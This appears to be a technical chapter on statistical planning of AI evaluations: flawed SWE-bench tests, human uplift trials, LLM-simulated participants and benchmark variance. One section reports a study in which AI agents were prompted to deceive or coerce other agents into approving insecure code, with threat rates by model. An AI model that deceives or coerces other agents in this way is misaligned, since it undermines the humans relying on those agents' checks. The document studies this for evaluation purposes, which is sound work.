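### Broken tests in SWE-bench

Automated tests can be wrong as well. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

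- 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular solution
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description never mentioned
- 5.1% had other flaws.

In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name.

The audit covered 138 tasks that a model often failed, not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Reviewing failures is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers, though it works well for finding tests that reject right ones.

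OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

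The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score come from broken ones. A simulation in which every model fails the broken tasks would therefore be wrong.

Broken tasks also differ from random grading mistakes because the same flaw affects every run, so repeated runs can't average it out. They belong in the simulation as a property of the task, for example `broken = rbinom(N, 1, 0.30)`. A paired comparison loses less power from broken tasks than from random mistakes, because both models face the same flaws. If a random 30% of tasks reject every answer, models A and B score 42% and 46.2%, and the comparison needs about 553 tasks for 80% power. It originally needed 385, and would need 998 with independent mistakes on 10% of answers.

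A comparison between two models is only fair if the benchmark's flaws affect both equally. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. An equally capable model that lacked such knowledge and failed all 31 tasks would score 6.2 percentage points lower. Evaluators can simulate this difference by giving each model its own chance of passing a broken task, though they will rarely know those chances.

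## How are randomised experiments with people and with AI agents planned?

The evaluations discussed so far measure models alone. Some decisions depend on what people can do with a model, for example whether it helps a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. Researchers can test this with a *randomised controlled trial*, in which they assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups' results. AI safety researchers often call such trials *human uplift studies*.

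Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but later events can still spoil the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several threats, including participants who drop out, control participants who secretly use AI, participants who influence one another, and models that change during the study. A simulation of a trial needs a rule for each of these, and for differences in skill.

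### What people add to the simulated world

People differ a great deal in skill, so results from the same person are correlated, like results on benchmark questions from the same source. If 50 people do ten tasks each and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 500 results give about as much information as 135 independent ones. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by having everybody do some tasks with AI and some without, because each person's skill then cancels out of the comparison. However, if people learn a technique from the AI and later use it on tasks without the AI, the measured difference shrinks.

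Dropout causes bias when it differs between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 30 would succeed with or without AI. If 20 people who would have failed get frustrated and leave the control group, 30 of the remaining 80 succeed (37.5%), and AI appears to reduce success by 7.5 percentage points. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure removes the bias in this example, but it also changes the estimand to the effect of AI on finishing the study and succeeding.

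*Spillover* occurs when one person's assignment affects another person's result, as when a student with AI helps a classmate without it. The guidelines recommend matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence one another, so researchers might assign whole classes. With 150 people in ten classes of 15 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.7, and the trial is about as precise as one that randomises 88 people individually.

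### When people ignore their assignment

Suppose 80% of the AI group and 20% of the control group actually use AI. If using it has the same effect on everybody, the difference between the groups is

measured effect = (0.8 − 0.2) × effect of use = 0.6 × effect of use

The number of participants needed for a given power depends on the square of the effect, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. For example, if people succeed 50% of the time with AI and 30% without it, a trial in which everybody complies needs about 90 people per group for 80% power. With the 80% and 20% figures, the groups' success rates are 46% and 34%, and each group needs about 258 people. If 15% of each group also leaves and counts as failing, the number rises to about 335. The program below simulates this last case:

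```r
one_trial <- function(n) {
  ai_group <- rep(0:1, each = n)
  uses_ai  <- rbinom(2 * n, 1, ifelse(ai_group == 1, 0.80, 0.20))
  stays    <- rbinom(2 * n, 1, 0.85)
  success  <- stays * rbinom(2 * n, 1, ifelse(uses_ai == 1, 0.50, 0.30))
  t.test(success ~ ai_group)$p.value <= 0.05
}

mean(replicate(10000, one_trial(n = 335)))
```

Comparing the people who used AI with those who didn't can bias the estimate of AI's effect, because keen or skilled people may be more likely to use AI. The GraphoGame analysis that kept only the more advanced players has the same flaw.

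Dividing the measured effect by 0.6 is safer. The result estimates the *complier average causal effect*, the effect on people who use AI when assigned to and don't otherwise. The estimate is valid only if nobody would do the opposite of whatever they were assigned and the assignment affects results only through AI use. Dividing doesn't restore the lost power, because it increases the standard error by the same factor as the effect.

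### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless materials on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

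The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that LLMs more than double a novice's chance of success.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial by simulation. They assumed the internet group would succeed at the three tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time, and the LLM group 58%, 85.5% and 63%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.4 between growing cells and producing a virus, since the second depends on the first. These assumptions gave success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% for completing all three tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power required about 75 people per group, using a one-sided test, which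 can detect only an improvement.

| | Internet group | LLM group |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Needed for 80% power from the actual baseline | 6.6% | roughly 22% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the forecasters had been right, the planned test would have had about 76% power. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, the trial would have had 80% power only if LLMs more than tripled that rate. If LLMs had multiplied it by 2.15, as the plan assumed, the LLM group's success rate would have been 14%, and detecting that difference with 90% power would have taken about 270 people per group.

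Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power if LLMs doubled the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and 73% if they tripled them (about 17.5%). Because there were so few successes, they had replaced the registered test with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative in small samples. Their power figures look too high for that test, as a binomial calculation gives only about 24% and 60%.

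The planned success rate for growing cells was close to the 55.3% that the internet group achieved. Most of the error came from the other two tasks. If people succeed at each of those about 40% less often than planned, the success rate for the whole sequence falls by nearly two thirds, from 18.8% to about 6.6%. An outcome that requires several successes in a row therefore needs much more cautious assumptions than a single task does. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to estimate the baseline, or longer studies that give people time to finish.

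Other departures from the plan mattered less. Twenty-five people, split almost evenly between the groups, left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. Excluding them changed the result for growing cells from 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059) to 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). The comparison that includes them is more trustworthy, because the exclusion depends on what people did after randomisation.

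Only four people in the internet group reported using AI, so contamination is very unlikely to have hidden a large effect. Use in the LLM group varied from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial estimates the effect of access to the best models available that summer, not the effect of any one model.

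After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also compared partial progress and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group reached the step. These analyses use much more of the data, but they were not planned, and getting further through a procedure is different from completing it. A future trial could make the number of steps completed its main outcome, which would probably give far more power for the same number of people.

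### Developers who won't work without AI

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. It randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked on some tasks with AI and some without. Developers were 19% slower when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

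METR then began a second experiment to see how AI's effect was changing, but concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to the current effect (METR, 2026). The main reason was that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the estimated benefit will be too low without them. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined.

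Selection affected the tasks as well. According to Moon (2026), a secondary account, between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all tasks take equally long without it. The average saving across all the developer's tasks is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, these make up a quarter of the remaining tasks, and the average saving falls to 12.5%. Randomising the submitted tasks gives an unbiased estimate of this 12.5% saving rather than the 20% saving across all tasks.

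A simulation can model this by making a task less likely to enter the trial the more AI would help with it. The strength of this effect is hard to choose, because nobody observes how long the withheld tasks would have taken. Researchers can at least ask developers to list all their tasks before mentioning the trial, then record which ones the developers leave out of the trial.

The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because some developers now run several AI agents at once. If a developer completes three tasks side by side in one hour, recording an hour for each triples the total. METR regarded the times from these developers as unreliable.

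Based on conversations with participants, METR still thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. But it describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted by Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI, and in one that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported gain in speed was threefold. However, the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such reports, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

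### Randomising the instructions given to agents

Experiments can also use AI agents as participants. Agents are cheaper than people and can start each run with no memory of the last one, which removes dropout and most learning. They can still fail to follow the experimental condition they were assigned.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent can push another into a bad decision. In three of their five environments, the first agent asks the second to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the approval rate with the rate in runs without this instruction.

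Many agents did not comply with the coercion prompt. When a Claude model was the first agent, it made a threat in at most two of the 600 runs with each partner. Across all models, the prompt raised the share of runs with a threat by 61.6 percentage points and the approval rate by 5.9 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimated effect of about 9.5 points for making a threat. However, the approval rate was also about 6 points above the baseline in runs with the coercion prompt but no threat, so the prompt seems to affect approvals partly in other ways. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 6 points.

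The experiment's own stopping rule can also bias the estimated effect. Baseline runs ended at the second agent's first decision, but runs with an influence prompt continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from the first agent, so the second agent had more chances to approve. In the pilot, the baseline approval rate was 4.8%. An agent that made four independent decisions at that rate would approve at least once in 17.9% of runs, which would look like an effect of 13 percentage points even if the prompt had no influence. Decisions within a conversation are surely not independent, so the true bias is probably smaller. Simulating both stopping rules with no influence would have revealed the problem before the experiment. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect.

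### How pooling changes the question

Smith and colleagues used a simulation to work out how small an effect they could detect. They took the baseline approval rate and the variation between scenarios and models from a pilot in one environment. They then increased the variation by half, in case the other environments were more variable. The pilot hadn't included deception, so they used the values for coercion instead.

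The experiment paired six models in the first role with three in the second, making 18 pairs. The table shows the smallest effects detectable with 80% power, in percentage points. The last column is for the analysis that keeps only runs in which the agents followed their instructions, assuming 40 usable runs per group in each scenario.

| Effect being estimated | 100 runs per group | 40 usable runs per group |
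|---|---|---|
| One pair, environment with three scenarios | 13–14 | 22 |
| One pair, environment with two scenarios | 17 | 28 |
| One pair, environment with one scenario | 24–25 | none below 40 |
| All 18 pairs in one environment | 4–7 | 5–10 |
| All pairs in the three approval environments | 2 | 3 |

Much of the weakness of the single-pair tests comes from correcting for 216 comparisons. With 40 runs per group and a 4.8% baseline, a single uncorrected test could detect a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. The correction raises that minimum to about 38 points by the normal approximation, before adding extra variation.

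The pooled analysis is far more powerful, but it estimates a different quantity, the average effect over these particular models and environments. That average can be far from the effect in almost all of them. In one environment, two agents negotiate a meeting time, and the first agent scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for a compromise and 0 for no deal. Among runs that followed the instructions, persuasion changed the score by only 0.02 on average, but the change for individual pairs ranged from −0.50 to +0.39.

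The effect depended a lot on the second agent. The published results average −0.31 when that agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.12 when it was Gemma 4 31B and +0.24 when it was GPT-5.4 Mini. Persuasion got better slots from some models but caused negotiations with others to break down. A company that wants to know whether its scheduling agent is easy to manipulate would learn almost nothing from the overall average of 0.02.

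Pooling also affects the uncertainty. The published standard error of the average is 0.014, which describes how much the average would vary if the researchers reran the same 18 pairs. If the pairs were a random sample of possible pairs, the variation between them would imply a standard error of roughly 0.07. The same distinction applies to tasks, where the target can be a fixed benchmark or a population of tasks. Evaluators who care about particular models should plan their experiments around those models, even if that means testing only a few.

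Several single-pair effects smaller than 40 points were statistically significant, so the plan was too pessimistic for this environment. The simulation had assumed yes-or-no outcomes, but most negotiation scores without persuasion were probably close to 0.5 and varied much less.

### Checking the false positive rate with 12 teams

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studies teams of three AI agents that trade in a prediction market. Each agent knows part of the information that determines whether an asset pays out, and the paper tests whether trading moves the price to the correct value. It finds no significant benefit from letting the agents post comments or trade for longer. This result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a benefit.

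The first wave had 1,772 markets but only 12 teams, and results from the same team are related, so Galanis estimated power by simulation. Each of the 1,000 repetitions kept the real design, added an effect of known size, generated new outcomes by resampling the *residuals* (the parts of the real results that the statistical model didn't explain), and applied the planned test. Part of each simulated residual was shared by the whole team. This method can help readers interpret a finished experiment, but it couldn't have been used to choose the number of teams because it needs the experiment's results.

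When no effect was added, the test gave a false positive in 4% to 7% of repetitions, depending on the treatment, compared with a target of 5%. A rate of 7% is almost three Monte Carlo standard errors above the target, so the test may be slightly too lenient for some treatments.

The power figures are less convincing. According to the simulation, the experiment had 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.0 units of error from extending a market from three rounds to six. But the standard error of that effect in the real data was 1.17, so an estimate of 2.0 would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. With 12 teams, 80% power requires a true effect of about 3.1 standard errors, or 3.6 units.

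This is probably because the simulated teams all respond to longer markets in the same way. A residual shared by all of a team's markets cancels out when the same team plays both short and long ones. If real teams respond differently, that variation doesn't cancel out, and running more markets with the same 12 teams won't remove it. A trial with people has the same problem if AI helps some of them and hinders others, so the simulation should let the effect vary between teams or people.

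### What the guidelines ask for and what trials do

The 2026 guidelines contain 33 recommendations under five principles. Four principles concern whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, whether the statistics support the result and whether it applies elsewhere, and the fifth is transparency. Among other things, the guidelines recommend that researchers use fixed versions of the models, monitor whether people follow their assignment and report how sensitive their results are to the analysis.

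For new causal claims, the guidelines set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05. This protects against false positives but requires about 70% more participants for 80% power. Under the biology trial's original assumptions, a two-sided test at this threshold would have needed almost twice as many people for 90% power.

Existing trials are much too small for that standard. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each of two groups and a success rate near 50%, a trial has 80% power only for differences of about 27 percentage points or more, or about 35 at the stricter threshold. A null result from a trial of that size is therefore only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

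Even so, practitioners mostly described difficulties with deciding what to measure, keeping the groups separate and knowing where the results apply. Paskov and colleagues therefore left statistical validity out of their framework. The interviewees were a small group found largely through one another, and only one worked at an AI company, so other teams may have different worries. Low power is also easy to overlook, because a trial that finds no effect looks the same whether or not an effect exists.

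Some of their advice is hard to combine. Fixing the model version keeps the treatment well defined, and Paskov and colleagues list stored versions of models among the practitioners' solutions. But by the end of a long trial, people may be using a better model. The biology trial accepted new models as they appeared, which kept it current but made its estimand vaguer. Fixing the version is clearly better for a short trial. In a long one, researchers could switch everyone in the AI group to the new model on a planned date and simulate an effect that grows after the switch, though they would have to guess how much it grows.

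One interviewee described a more basic confusion, which is that studies usually measure how well people use AI now, while those making safety decisions often want to know how well people will use it after a few more years of practice. A larger sample only makes the estimate of current skill more precise. Estimating future skill requires either participants who already have that practice or an explicit assumption about how much it would help.

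## Can language models stand in for people when a study is planned?

The planners of the biology trial had to guess how often novices would succeed with and without AI, and their guesses were far too high. Some researchers now get such estimates from a language model. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds of people. This gives them an estimated effect and variance to use in a sample-size formula before they recruit anyone.

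Using a language model to play a study's participants is also called simulation, but it differs from the programs described so far. In the previous section's trial program, the control group's success rate is a parameter, 0.30, which anybody can see, question and change. Here the success rate comes from the language model's output, and nobody can point to the assumption behind it. The planner doesn't choose the true effect either, so there is no known value to measure bias or coverage against. The only way to find out whether the numbers are accurate is to compare them with data from real people.

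### Effect sizes from simulated participants

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of simulating people with a language model, using data from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and the participants then answered surveys and took part in five published experiments. For each simulation, the model received the person's demographic details, a short self-description, their survey answers, their interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

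The table shows how many participants per condition each experiment would need for 80% power, calculated from the effect among real people and from the effects in two of the five kinds of simulation. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

| Subject of the experiment | Real effect (d) | Needed for the real effect | Implied by interviews | Implied by demographics |
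|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and the perceived size of a harm | 0.41 | 94 | 20 | 4 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions (total, not per condition) | 0.37 | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Outsiders who step into a conflict | 0.90 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 145 | 7 | 2 |
| Dehumanisation and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 10,075 | 4,194 | 311 |

Sample sizes based on the interview simulations would be 3 to 20 participants per condition, but detecting the real effects requires 21 to 145. These ranges exclude the last experiment, where real people showed no significant effect. A researcher who recruited 20 people per condition for the experiment on intent would have about 25% power. With seven per condition, the experiment on trust would have less than 10% power.

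The shortfall is this large because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. For two groups, 80% power and an effect measured in standard deviations,

participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Doubling the assumed effect cuts the required sample to a quarter. An effect of 0.4 needs 98 people per group, and an effect of 0.8 needs about 25. If the planner assumes 0.8 and the true effect is 0.4, the power is 29%. If the assumed effect is five times the true one, the sample falls to four people per group and the power to about 9%.

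The finished study can then seem to confirm the forecast, because significant results from underpowered studies exaggerate the effect. If the true effect is 0.4, a significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 39% with 25 people per group. With four people per group, the estimate is at least three and a half times the true effect.

Park and colleagues found that the median simulated effect was 4.9 times the real one when the model had both the interview and the survey answers, and 8.2 times when it had only demographic details. One cause is that simulated people are too much alike. In the experiment on trust, all 513 simulations based only on demographic details in one condition chose the same option, and only 1 of 539 in the other condition did. The simulated effect was 32 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 among real people.

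Replacing the simulated standard deviation with one from a human pilot would help, but not enough. For the simulations built from interviews and surveys, the smaller spread accounts for about 37% of the exaggeration on a logarithmic scale. A fivefold exaggeration therefore comes from a spread 1.8 times too small and a difference between conditions 2.8 times too large. After correcting the spread, the planner would still recruit only about an eighth of the people needed.

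The simulations were reasonably good at predicting individuals. Given interviews and surveys, the model gave the same answer as the real person to 72.8% of the questions from a long-running American social survey, while people agreed with their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time. But as with LLM judges, a comparison between groups can be wrong despite high agreement if the model's mistakes differ between the groups. Suppose half of the people in each group would say yes, and the model predicts 90% of each group correctly. If all its mistakes are towards yes in one group and towards no in the other, it will predict 60% yes in the first and 40% in the second, a 20-point difference that doesn't exist.

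Something like this may have happened in the experiment on dehumanisation. Simulations based on demographic details and on self-descriptions showed a significant effect, and those based on survey answers showed a significant one in the opposite direction. The problem seems to be common. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate 156 studies in psychology and management with language models. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, so a planner who relies on such a model will seldom learn that an experiment isn't worth running.

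The simulations may be better at ranking experiments. Across the five studies, the effects simulated using interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99, and the researchers had picked experiments whose effects should be detectable with 1,000 people or fewer. Five of the researchers also have a stake in companies that simulate people with AI, though this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

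### Agreement that a constant zero would also reach

Researchers often defend a simulation by showing that its effects match human ones, commonly with an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, such as 0.20 standard deviations, and declare a match if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies entirely within it.

In November 2026, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, pointed out that a "simulation" that always predicts no effect can pass this test too. It passes whenever

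size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

Suppose an experiment with 556 people per group finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. The effect plus 1.645 standard errors is 0.15, so a model that always predicts zero effect would pass a test that requires matching the human result within 0.20. Researchers can calculate this before running a simulation. Passing the test on such an experiment provides little evidence about whether the model responds to the treatment.

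In the dehumanisation experiment, for example, the human effect was 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.06, so a constant prediction of zero would have passed at a margin of 0.20. None of the Claude Opus 5.5 simulations passed in any of the five experiments.

Shao and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-4's predictions for a public archive of 70 survey experiments. They examined 156 comparisons that the original researchers had hypothesized about, again with a margin of 0.20.

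| Prediction | Matches out of 156 | Matches where a constant zero fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | 72 | 0 |
| True effect of zero, plus noise like GPT-4's | 61.4 (expected) | 1.6 (expected) |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-4, rescaled | 76 | 22 |

GPT-4 matched 58 human effects, fewer than a baseline that always predicted zero effect, and the baseline also matched 42 of those 58 (72%). GPT-4's predictions were still informative, because they had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects and matched 16 effects that the baseline missed, about ten times as many as noise would.

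A planner could use that information to rescale a model's predictions, as in the last row. For each experiment, the researchers multiplied GPT-4's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments. Compared with always predicting zero, the original predictions reduced mean squared error by only 10%, while the rescaled ones reduced it by 66%. But rescaling requires a collection of similar experiments with human results. Survey researchers have one, but the practitioners' review of human uplift studies in the previous section covered only 16 trials.

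Dividing every simulated effect by five would be no substitute, because simulated effects are sometimes too small already. The same paper simulated two experiments that told people how many others cared about climate change. Real participants' beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, but those of Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated participants shifted by only 0.065. A planner who relied on the smaller number would recruit about 29 times as many people as needed. The researchers decided to emphasise this outcome after seeing the data, so it may be an extreme case. On the intentions that the experiments mainly measured, Sonnet passed three of four equivalence tests, but predicting zero effect every time would have passed all four.

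### Simulated users in agent benchmarks

Language models also stand in for people during an evaluation. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles requests about flights or online orders, and another model plays the customer. Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. On 115 retail tasks, its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. Two identical agents could therefore differ by nearly 9 percentage points if each were tested with a different simulated customer.

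They then gave people 18 of the tasks, chosen so that success with a simulated customer was spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with American participants. These averages are close only because large errors cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated attempts. The average gap between simulated and human success rates across difficulty levels, called the *calibration error*, was 15.1 percentage points.

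Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted them. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time. But the sorting can't easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks. The average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so new runs of tasks that scored 60% should on average do slightly better, not much worse. The calibration error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points), with whom the agent succeeded less often, than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

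A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained about the agent's mistakes, which raised the agent's success rate above its rate with people. They also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1 doing so by 18% of the scale. On a 0–100 index combining behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

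For planning, the calibration error for task success matters more than the index it is part of. When GPT-4o played the customer, this error was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the best index, had an error of 11.9 points. An unrealistically polite simulated customer may therefore still give a usable first guess at a success rate.

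Each study kept the agent fixed, so neither shows whether simulated users preserve the difference between two agents, which is what a planner most needs to know. Simulated users may hide that difference. For example, if one agent is better at getting information from vague customers, its advantage will not show up with a simulated customer who volunteers everything.

When no real users are available, evaluators can at least limit what they claim. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain discharge instructions to 320 simulated hospital patients. Two physicians talked to 48 of these patients to check that they were realistic, and the paper describes the benchmark as a screening step before evaluation with people. Its confidence intervals account for variation in which cases were chosen, but not for differences between simulated and real patients.

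### Testing the analysis with awkward data

Hullman and colleagues suggest that language models can help in planning a study even if they don't predict people correctly. A planner can ask a model for many different datasets, including ones that break the assumptions of the planned analysis, and check whether the analysis still works. The planner can choose the effect size without the model, for example by using the smallest difference that would change a decision.

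Suppose a trial will compare how long two groups of 50 people take over a task. The planner expects an average of about 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 15, so the minimum detectable effect is 8.4 minutes. A language model, asked what could go wrong, might suggest that somebody will leave the page open overnight. If one person in each group has a recorded time of 600 minutes, the standard deviation rises to about 77 minutes and the minimum detectable effect to 43 minutes. The planner can then switch to an analysis that extreme values hardly affect, such as a test based on ranks. The suggestion is useful even if the model cannot estimate how often this happens, because the planner can make the frequency a parameter of the simulation and try several values.

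Language models can also add some precision after real people have taken part. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct an LLM judge, can correct simulated participants' responses in the same way. The gains so far are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones added at most as much precision as 1,275 more human decisions would have. At that rate, a trial that needs 400 people would still need about 355.

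## How closely do planned figures match real evaluations?

Every power and coverage figure in a plan comes from simulated data. Researchers can test how well such figures carry over to real evaluations by making a prediction from one set of real results and checking it against another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) did this for evaluations that take many tasks from a few sources.

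### Predicting how much real scores vary

One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems built from templates, each of which produces many variants of a problem with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and recorded how much the scores varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

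To see whether evaluators could have predicted this increase, Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from templates based on 15 original questions, then measured the increase on templates based on 85 others. The estimate was 0.74, so the textbook design effect predicts that using only ten templates multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52.

The textbook formula fell short because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. At one of the three difficulty levels, the 100-template plan used 30 of the 40 available templates. Any two sets of 30 share at least 20 templates, so their scores differ less than the scores of two independent sets would. The *finite-population correction* allows for this by multiplying the variance between templates by 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. With a correction for each level, the predicted factor was 3.49.

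The table shows how much each plan multiplies the standard deviation, compared with 100 templates or 40 random SWE-bench tasks. All figures are medians.

| Plan | Textbook formula | With correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems** | | | |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
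| **SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks** | | | |
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Qiu used the public results of ten randomly chosen coding systems to predict how much the SWE-bench Verified scores of 119 others would vary. The prediction was within 3% of the typical system's figure for every plan except the one with a single repository. But systems differed a lot. With two repositories, the middle half had factors between 1.13 and 1.37, and a quarter had factors above 1.37. The prediction error also depended on which ten systems were chosen, and was mostly between −7% and +18%.

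Both tests were fairly easy, because GSM-Symbolic involved only one model and the pilot systems on SWE-bench had attempted the same 500 tasks as the systems whose scores Qiu predicted. The results support using old data to plan the evaluation of a typical new system on an existing benchmark, but they provide little evidence about a new benchmark or an unusual system. An accurate prediction of the spread also doesn't rule out bias. Giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks.

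### Where the corrected intervals worked and failed

With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 54% of the time. Qiu widened it by the textbook factor of 2.77, which is correct here because the ordinary standard error is also calculated as if the supply of templates were unlimited. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% across the plans with fewer templates.

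Earlier results were especially useful when an evaluation had very few sources. On SWE-bench, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Intervals widened using the correlation from the earlier pilot had 94% to 95% coverage.

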